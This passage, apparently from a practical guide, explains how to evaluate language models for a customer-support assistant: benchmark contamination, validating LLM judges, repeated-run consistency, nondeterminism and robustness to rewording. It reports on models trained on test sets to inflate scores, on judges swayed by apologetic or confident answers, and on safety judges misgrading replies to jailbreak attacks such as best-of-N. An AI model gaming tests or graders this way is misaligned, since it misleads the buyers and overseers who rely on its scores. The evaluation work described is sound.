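A model may score well because its training data included the test questions, often with their answers, a problem called contamination. If a fifth of a benchmark's questions have leaked, a model that answers all of those correctly and 80% of the new ones will score 84%. That four-point gain is larger than the gap between first and fifth place on a maths leaderboard from Scale AI, which was less than two points. Liang and colleagues could not rule out contamination in 2022, because most developers disclosed little about their training data.

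In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained small, old models on the public test data of HELM Lite. They trained one model, with only 69 million parameters, on the test questions of MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. It then scored 89.71% on those questions, while the best model on the official leaderboard scored 80.9%. The small model scored below 3% on the other nine scenarios.

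The researchers then trained models on nine test sets at once and held out OpenBookQA. Two of the models beat the leaderboard's best score on all nine but got 0% on OpenBookQA. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the 0% suggests that these models had not even learned to give an answer in the right form.

This proves that a model can score high on public questions without any general ability. It does not show that any developer cheated, or how far accidental leaks inflate the scores of ordinary models. A buyer would notice within minutes that such a model, with only 69 million parameters, couldn't hold a conversation. A capable model whose score is four points too high is harder to detect, and a public benchmark alone cannot reveal the error.

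Keeping test questions private makes it harder for developers to train on them. Scale AI features a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, since the developer could train on them afterwards. The supplier is even better protected because nobody else has its refund cases. It should keep them off the web and check that the model provider does not train on customers' inputs. Private questions do not protect against selective reporting, however. A developer that secretly tests 20 variants and publishes the best score benefits from luck, as the supplier would if it tried 20 sets of instructions.

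### What people use now

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the code and existing leaderboards stay online and volunteers fix faults when they can, but the leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. Tests may also stop working as providers retire models or change their APIs. In November 2026, the software directory Enterprise DNA reported no new release in 90 days and a median wait of 52 days for a first reply to a reported problem. A team can still run HELM on its own computers, but should check that each test works before relying on it.

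The usual alternatives for running tests are lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. lm-evaluation-harness is convenient for standard benchmarks. Inspect also handles tasks in which a model takes several steps and uses tools, so its tests can be closer to what the supplier's assistant does when it looks up an account and proposes a refund.

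Other organisations publish results for current models. Artificial Analysis compares quality, price and speed. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index with confidence bounds. GPT-4 led that index for about a year from March 2023, but no later model has held the lead for much more than three months, so a choice of model can quickly go out of date.

Arena, which rates models from people's votes between pairs of answers, also lists the cost per task. On its maths leaderboard in late 2026, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting had nearly the same rating (1,508 and 1,504), but their median costs per task were $0.01 and $0.14. If support conversations cost the same as those maths tasks, 20,000 a day would cost about $200 with the first model and $2,800 with the second. None of these sites reports calibration and robustness alongside accuracy on every task,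 as HELM did in 2022, so a buyer has to measure those itself.

### From leaderboard to shortlist

Published results are good for ruling models out. The supplier can start with its fixed requirements, such as price, supported languages and where the provider stores data. It can then ignore the overall rank and pick the few benchmarks that resemble its work, perhaps sorting customer messages, following instructions and answering from documents. Liang and colleagues similarly recommended identifying the scenarios and metrics that matter for the use before reading the results. Models whose confidence intervals overlap with the leader's should stay on the list, along with a cheaper one that is only slightly worse.

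The scores on such a list can't show that a model is fit for the job, because public benchmarks don't include the supplier's refund rules, documents or tools. The supplier should therefore build a working version of the assistant on each of three or four shortlisted models and compare these versions on its development cases. It should save the 3,000 unseen refund cases to test the version it picks.

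## Checking the automatic grader

To count wrong refund promises in 3,000 test conversations, the supplier needs a grader, either a person or a program, to decide whether each conversation contains one. The grader's mistakes distort the measured failure rate. If it wrongly flags one good conversation in 20, a flawless assistant will appear to fail 150 of the 3,000 tests.

### Ways to grade an answer

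The simplest method is exact match, which HELM used for multiple-choice questions. It also works for much of what an agent does through tools, such as proposing a €40 refund on the right account. It fails on free text, because "You'll get €40 back" and "We owe you forty euros" mean the same thing but share almost no words.

Similarity scores are meant to solve this by measuring how close an answer is to a reference in wording or meaning, but they are hard to interpret. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) put 11,528 questions from Reddit to five small models and compared the answers with people's replies. The models scored 85.3% to 86.6% on BERTScore, a popular similarity measure. When the researchers instead compared each question's replies with an answer to a different question, the scores were only one to three points lower.

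People can grade any text, preferably with a rubric, a written list of requirements such as "states the current price". But reading one day's 20,000 conversations would take 667 hours at two minutes each. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, can apply the same rubric quickly and cheaply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes such judges as the de facto standard for evaluation at scale.

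Judges also tend to favour long or confident answers and their own output, as Arawjo (2026) points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an earlier experiment in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A support assistant often apologises, so the supplier can't assume that a judge will grade it fairly.

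### Comparing the judge with people

The supplier should start with a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the reply promise money that the refund policy does not allow?" It should then draw a random sample of conversations. Two people who know the policy should label each conversation separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

Suppose they label 200 conversations. Both find a failure in 30 and both pass 150. They disagree about the other 20, with each person flagging ten that the other passed. They agree on 90%, but some of that agreement is luck. Each flags 20% of the conversations, so if they had flagged at random they would still have agreed on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

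κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. If two experts get a low kappa, the question is probably too vague, and no judge can match both of them. They should rewrite the question and label a new sample.

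Once the two people have settled their disagreements, the supplier runs the judge on the same conversations and calculates two rates. The catch rate (sensitivity) is the share of real failures that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flags; one minus this rate is the specificity. If the supplier used some of the labels to improve the judge's instructions, it needs unused labels for this step. Arawjo notes that evaluation tools rarely keep the two sets apart.

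A random sample may contain too few failures to measure the judge's catch rate precisely. If 2% of conversations fail, 1,000 of them contain about 20 failures. A judge that catches 18 of those 20 could have a true catch rate between about 70% and 97%. The supplier can add known failures from complaints to measure the catch rate more precisely, as long as it leaves them out when estimating how common failures are.

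The supplier should repeat the comparison for each important subgroup, such as each language, topic and assistant version. The worked example below shows why.

### When failures are rare

Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers are real failures. The judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. In 10,000 conversations:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 180 | 20 | 200 |
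| Good answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The judge gives a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 180 of its 670 flags (27%) are correct. Its verdicts still match the truth 94.9% of the time. Kappa is only 0.40, which makes it a better warning than the agreement rate. A judge that passed everything would have 98% agreement but a kappa of zero.

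If the supplier knows both rates, it can correct the result. The reported rate is made up of caught failures and false alarms:

reported = true × catch rate + (1 − true) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (reported − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LLM judges and added a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the test results and the judge's error rates.

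That uncertainty can be very large. If the supplier measured the false-alarm rate on 200 good answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%, and the corrected failure rate could be anything from 5.3% down to below zero. With 2,000 good answers, the corrected rate would still range from about 0.9% to 3.1%. If people labelled 2,000 random conversations without using the judge, the range would be narrower, about 1.4% to 2.6%.

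Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge beats human grading with the same number of labels. This is easiest when half of all answers are failures, and even then the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time on both good and bad answers. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

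The judge's error rates can also differ between groups. Suppose its 5% false-alarm rate is an average of 4% in the supplier's main language and 14% in a second language, which a tenth of customers use. If the supplier uses the average to correct the results for both groups, it will report a failure rate of 0.8% in the main language and 12.4% in the second, although the true rate is 2% in both.

For a limit as strict as one wrong refund promise in 1,000, the supplier can use the judge as a filter instead. Staff read every conversation the judge flags and check whether it really failed. Because the judge misses a tenth of failures, the supplier needs about 3,330 tests without a confirmed failure rather than 3,000, but staff read only about 170 of those conversations.

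### Combining human and judge labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise. People label a random sample, and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger set of other conversations. The estimate is:

estimate = h + λ(a − s)

Here h is the failure rate that people found in the sample, s is the failure rate measured by the judge in the same sample, and a is the rate measured by the judge in the larger set. The weight λ sets how much to trust the judge.

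Suppose people label 1,000 conversations and find that 2.2% are failures. The judge flags 7.0% of that sample but 6.7% of the larger set, so the sample probably has a slightly higher failure rate than the larger set. The best weight for this judge is about 0.27, which gives an estimate of 2.2 + 0.27 × (6.7 − 7.0) = 2.1%. The judge's over-flagging cancels out because it raises both of its rates equally. With a weight of 1, the judge's noise would make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone.

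*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses PPI to compare translation systems. When judge labels far outnumber human ones, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between judge and human scores. When two systems are compared, the correlation is between the judge's and the humans' score differences. In the supplier's example the correlation is 0.48 and its square is 0.23, so 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's labels give an estimate about as precise as 1,300 human labels alone. If 20% of answers were failures, the same judge would save about two-thirds of the human labels.

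As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worthwhile when the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. By that standard, the supplier's judge is barely usable for estimating a rare failure, despite its 90% catch rate. Arawjo's software needs at least 15 human labels to calculate anything. That is a bare minimum, since 15 random conversations would usually contain no failures.

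PPI and the Rogan–Gladen correction depend on different assumptions. If the supplier labels a sample in July and failures become more common in January, PPI with the old labels will be biased, as Lee and colleagues showed. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the judge's error rates have stayed the same, but the judge may also make more mistakes on January's unfamiliar questions. The safest solution is to label a new random sample from the conversations being measured, which also makes PPI valid.

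### Comparing two versions

When a team compares two versions of a model, measuring the judge's errors once and applying the same error rates to both can make the worse version look better. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example using biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

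The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, known as Youden's J, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error. PPI with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models.

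The problem remains even when the grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false "significant" difference was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent grader adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one version looks statistically significant.

### Where judges do well and badly

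Some of the worst results come from tests with hostile users. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels, on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than guessing. Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. One judge scored 45% on one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% on another's. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some topics they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

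These errors matter most for attacks that try thousands of variations and count as successful if the judge flags any reply. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, 100 harmless replies have a 99% chance of producing at least one flag. In one comparison, an attack of this kind, best-of-N, seemed the most successful, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that were correct. This adjustment ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, so it can only lower a success rate.

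The near-chance accuracy applies to difficult cases, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The four judges are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Judges can also fail without an attacker. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, had two experts and a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, grade 100 answers about UK public health guidance. The kappas were:

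| Criterion | Two experts | Judge and expert 1 | Judge and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

An answer was faithful if it added nothing to the guidance and factually consistent if it reported the guidance accurately. The judge agreed with the experts on faithfulness about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but its agreement with them on factual consistency was close to chance. With only 100 answers, most of these kappas have a margin of error of 0.15 to 0.2, which is too small to explain the gap between the two criteria.

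Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, found nearly the opposite pattern. Two judges checked 220 short texts that two models had written from lists of facts. The older model, T5-large, left out facts in 11 texts; one judge caught 10 of these and the other caught 9. T5-large also made 10 errors that were contradictions or garbled names, of which one judge caught all 10 and the other caught 8. But the two models together added plausible, unsupported details to 12 texts, and the judges flagged only one. Nearly all the newer model's errors were of this kind, so agreement on faithfulness, measured by kappa, was 0.07 and −0.03 on its texts, compared with 0.56 and 0.75 on T5-large's. The true agreement may be even lower, because the person who settled disputed labels could see the judges' explanations.

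The name of a criterion is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can apply it. The size of the error probably matters more. In Krishnappa and colleagues' experiment, three judges agreed closely when they graded a mixture of real answers and answers to the wrong question, but they separated the five models only weakly. The experiment had no human grades for comparison, so it can't show whether the judges were right.

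Judgements of taste are even harder. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choice between two answers in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. People disagree about these choices, so even an ideal judge would agree with them less than 100% of the time.

Judges do best when an error is obvious and they have the material to check it, such as a short list of facts. They do worst on subtle errors, on questions where experts disagree, and on text unlike the examples used to validate them. The supplier can make the task easier by giving the judge the current tariff sheet and asking whether each price in the reply matches it, rather than whether the reply is accurate.

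A team should also keep the judge's version and instructions fixed, and validate the judge again if either changes. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) found in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* that switching judges changed faithfulness scores but preserved the ranking of the systems. If an assistant's score rises from 92% to 95% after a change of judge, the new judge may therefore be the only cause.

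## Measuring whether the system succeeds every time

Once the supplier trusts its grader, it can run each test several times. A language model often gives different answers to the same question, so one correct answer doesn't show that the next customer who asks that question will also get a correct answer.

### Two ways to score repeated runs

For a given task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal ordinary accuracy. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

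Suppose a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. The estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If the assistant answers a question about moving house correctly in five of six runs, pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. Only one run failed, so every choice contains a correct answer and pass@4 is 100%. Five of the 15 choices leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The tester calculates each metric for every task, then averages it across tasks.

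With only a few runs, raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average, because good luck raises the result by more than bad luck lowers it. For an observed rate of 5/6, this method gives 48%.

Pass@k suits work where a reliable check, such as a programmer's automatic tests, can pick out the successful attempt. A customer who gets a wrong price, however, has no reason to ask again. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents for business software, reports pass^5 and omits pass@k because repeated retries don't match the intended use. A buyer should check which measure a vendor is quoting, because the two can differ widely. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

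### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same question often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and should therefore give the same answer every time.

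Rounding can make a model answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then change too.

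*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order changes. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. When Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different answers. After it made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly.

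Serving software has begun to adopt this fix, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but the type and number of chips can also change the output. Reusing the same random seed doesn't solve the problem either, because a seed controls only the random draw, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. LLM judges vary for the same reasons, so rerunning the grading may give slightly different results.

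The supplier rents its model and can't control how requests are batched, so it should spread its repeated runs over the day, including the evening peak. Even if the answers were identical, the assistant could be quoting the same wrong price every time. Differences in how customers word their questions are a separate source of variation.

### Repeated runs on customer-service tasks

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test agents that handle shop orders and airline bookings. Each task has a database, a written company policy, and tools for looking up and changing records. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, the customer wants whichever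 saves more money.

Conversations can take different routes, but each task has only one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct version and checks that the agent gave the customer the required facts. This is quick and objective, but it can miss cases where the agent breaks a rule. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without asking for confirmation may still pass.

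OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on one try in 2024, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It must therefore have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and rarely on others.

A stable average score can hide variation between runs on individual tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran 50 tasks repeatedly and compared the results with previously recorded scores. Results varied on 18% of the tasks for one GPT model and on 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. Yet each model's average score hardly moved, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Of the 24 tasks that an agent passed at least once in five runs, it passed only 12 every time.

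For the same reason, a team that changes its assistant should compare the old and new versions task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends paired statistical tests for this, because pass^k could stay the same while the assistant improves on some tasks and starts failing others. Five runs per task is a common compromise between precision and cost. The supplier could run 300 development cases five times each, or 1,500 conversations in total.

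### Humanity's First Exam

Customer-service tasks have many steps, so an agent can fail them for many reasons. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency on short questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four near-identical prompts and ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models. For each model, they calculated pass^4 for every prompt and multiplied the four results in a family. The product is the probability that the model answers correctly all 16 times, four for each prompt.

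The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when all 16 draws had to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on all 16. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on one try and 29.4 points behind on all 16. Part of the 16-draw gap is due to refusals, since Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, which lowered its 16-draw score by 4.4 points.

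Across the models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half came from prompts it failed in only some runs. The split varies by model. On single prompts, GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass@4 of 97.9% and a pass^4 of 97.5%, so nearly all its failures were on prompts it failed every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, scored 83.6% and 52.6%, so it often gave both right and wrong answers to the same prompt.

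One run is enough to expose a failure that happens every time, provided the team has thought of the question, but it has only a 17% chance of exposing a failure that happens in one run out of six.

Failures were also surprisingly narrow. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four prompts and answered the other three correctly in every run. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. A correct answer to one question is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer a very similar question correctly.

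Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its 16-draw score rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on vision tasks. If the supplier lets customers send photographs of their meters, it should test the model's readings of them separately and repeatedly.

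These rates do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary traffic, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a trial panel had failed it. The collection is therefore much harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be. People got 90.8% of the answers right, but they were tested only once on each family's original prompt, so there is no human score for 16 draws to compare with the models' scores.

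### The Princeton study

An operator also needs to know how an agent copes with changed conditions, whether it can tell when it is wrong, and how much damage its errors do. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who proposed making reliability a separate objective, took ideas from aviation and nuclear safety and divided reliability into four parts. Each has a score from 0 to 1:

- Consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
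- Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. A fall from 80% to 72% gives 0.9.
- Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The main score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.
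- Safety is 1 minus the share of tasks with a rule violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps all the measures separate and calls for setting minimum results before testing starts, much like the supplier's limits.

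The formula for outcome consistency is:

Outcome consistency = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task t. Suppose two versions of the supplier's assistant both have 90% accuracy. Version A always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, so pₜ is 1 or 0 for every task and its outcome consistency is 1.0. Version B completes every task in 90% of runs, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. Pass^8 is 90% for A and 43% for B. The supplier can find the tasks that A fails and send them to staff, but with B any task might fail.

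This score means little without accuracy, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one with 71.1% accuracy scores 0.71. Running each task only a few times also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, version B would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, since it would succeed all five times on 59% of its tasks. Scores in the study's early preprint can't be compared with the final ones, because the preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results.

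Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and file handling, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. The agents attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

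The researchers then changed the conditions. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users ("latest census pls"). In other runs, a program injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of the agent's tool calls, or changed the format of the data. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose far less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Reliability may have risen less partly because its scores had less room to rise. Even the agent with 16.7% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.69. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

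At a 20% fault rate, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, but this is weak evidence that an agent could cope with a real outage, because the agents saw errors on only about 2% of calls. After injecting a fault, the program retried the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three retries failed only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time.

Rewording caused more trouble, and the agents' scores for it ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where the tools allow only a few courses of action. Several lost much more on GAIA, where misreading a question can lead the agent to start with the wrong web search.

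Calibration, which the study measures as 1 minus the expected calibration error, improved in recent models. Agents were less good at telling their successes from their failures. The researchers measured this by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the agent had been more confident about the success. The agents scored 0.54 to 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent, with 80.0% accuracy, had the lowest score. Newer models were generally better at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

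The study used only 26 τ-bench tasks, so one task changes a model's accuracy by nearly four points, and small differences between models on that benchmark mean little. It also used only one agent program per benchmark, and a different program might make the same model more or less reliable.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

Companies may not be able to get consistency just by waiting for more accurate models. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Below that point, two models with equal accuracy can differ as much as versions A and B. The team's newest results partly support its view. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, according to Princeton.

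Later models offer a stronger test. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks from shops, travel, insurance and staff support. As in τ-bench, a program checked the final state of the records. Four of the results were:

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass^20 (%) | Pass^20 as a share of pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 71 |
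| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 46.9 | 80 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3 | 11.8 | 25 |

The comparison between OpenAI's two models supports the optimistic view of reliability. GPT-6 Astra is 12 points more accurate than the older GPT-5.2, and its pass^20 is four times as high. On Humanity's First Exam, accuracy on one try also rose, from 85.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 93.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, and the 16-draw score rose from 49.7% to 73.7%.

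Kimi-K3 is almost exactly as accurate as GPT-6 Astra but far less consistent, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would think the two were interchangeable. Consistency has improved a great deal in some recent models, and the Princeton study's pessimism about progress looks partly out of date. Its argument for measuring consistency separately still holds. The supplier should run its development cases several times on every shortlisted model, especially if the models are similarly accurate.

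### When to hand over to a person

An assistant that sometimes fails can still be useful if it passes the right conversations to staff. If its confidence is well calibrated, the supplier can set the threshold by cost. It should hand over when:

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of a handover

If an error costs €40 and handing a conversation to staff costs €4, the assistant should hand over whenever its confidence in its answer is below 90%. This threshold assumes that staff get the answer right. If the assistant is overconfident, it will hand over too few conversations.

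Confidence scores can still be useful when the percentages are wrong, as long as failures tend to get lower scores than successes. Suppose an assistant would fail in 1,000 of the day's 20,000 conversations, and staff can take over 2,000. If the scores are uninformative, handing staff the 2,000 lowest-scoring conversations removes about 100 failures, and the failure rate in the rest stays at about 5%. If those 2,000 include 500 of the failures, the rate in the rest falls to 2.8%.

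The supplier can check this before release by calculating accuracy on the graded test conversations above each confidence cut-off. When Rabanser and colleagues did this, most models' confidence was somewhat useful on GAIA. On τ-bench, which is closer to the supplier's work, using most models' confidence to decide which tasks to hand over was no better than choosing at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

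The study collected confidence ratings after the agent had finished, which is too late if the agent has already promised a refund. The supplier's assistant should draft its reply and rate its confidence before sending the reply or handing over. It could also draft the reply three times and hand over if the drafts disagree about the price or the refund. This triples the drafting and catches only intermittent failures, because an assistant that makes the same mistake every time will produce drafts that agree.

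Some conversations, such as reports of a burning smell from the meter, should go to a person at once, however confident the assistant is.

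## Testing wording, typing errors, dialects and languages

Repeated runs test the assistant on only one wording of a question. Customers ask the same thing in many ways, so the supplier also has to vary the wording and check that the answers stay correct.

### From one question to a set of variants

The tester takes real questions from past messages and writes several versions of each, for example with typing errors, cut to a few words, or buried in a long story. Two people then compare each version with the original and decide whether the same answer is still correct. Wang and Zhao (2024) had ten experts review the altered questions in *RUPBench* and accepted a version if six approved it. That is lenient for a release decision, because four experts might still think the version flawed. The supplier can instead drop any version on which its two checkers disagree.

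The assistant then answers every version. Suppose the supplier tests 200 questions in six wordings:

| Wording | Right answers out of 200 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | 95 |
| No capitals or punctuation | 189 | 94.5 |
| Typing errors | 186 | 93 |
| A few words only | 182 | 91 |
| Buried in a long story | 178 | 89 |
| Written by a language learner | 172 | 86 |

The mean is 91.4%, and the best and worst wordings differ by nine points. To estimate accuracy in real use, the supplier should weight each wording by how often it appears in the logs. Suppose the assistant also gets 150 of the questions right in all six wordings, which gives a worst-case score of 75%.

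Some of that fall from 95% to 75% is ordinary variation between runs. The supplier can measure that variation by asking each question six times in its original wording. If the assistant gets 88% of the questions right all six times, variation between runs accounts for seven points of the fall, and the changes of wording account for the other 13.

An assistant could pass all these tests by ignoring details it ought to notice. Testers therefore also need contrast sets, which pair each question with a slightly edited version that has a different answer. For example, if a contract allows cancellation within 14 days, "Can I cancel 10 days after signing?" could be paired with "Can I cancel 20 days after signing?" The assistant passes only if it answers both correctly, so one that always says yes would fail every pair despite getting half the questions right.

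HELM includes a few such edits. Bedi and colleagues (2025) made a related edit to medical exam questions, replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell substantially. A model that had only learned to recognise the usual answer would fail this test.

### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied many small changes to existing benchmarks. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used four kinds of perturbation:

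- Word manipulation adds typing errors or extra spaces, splits or merges words, or removes small words such as "of".
- Prompt padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the text.
- Prompt augmentation adds material such as a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question.

The researchers had GPT-5 compare 2,400 altered questions with the originals to check that the riskiest word changes had kept the meaning. It found that the meaning had changed in five, some of them involving phrases such as "greater than". Human experts agreed with 94% of its judgments on a smaller sample.

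Brittlebench also separates the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, and p the average of these shares over all n questions. The variance of the right and wrong answers splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ between questions + (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The brittleness score is the variation between wordings of the same question divided by the total variation, which also includes differences in item difficulty.

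In the earlier example of 100 questions in five wordings, 25 of the 500 answers were wrong. If the same five questions fail in every wording, every pᵢ is 0 or 1 and the brittleness score is 0%. If 25 questions each fail in one wording, pᵢ is 0.8 for those questions. The second part is then 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04, the total is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the score is 0.04 / 0.0475, or 84%.

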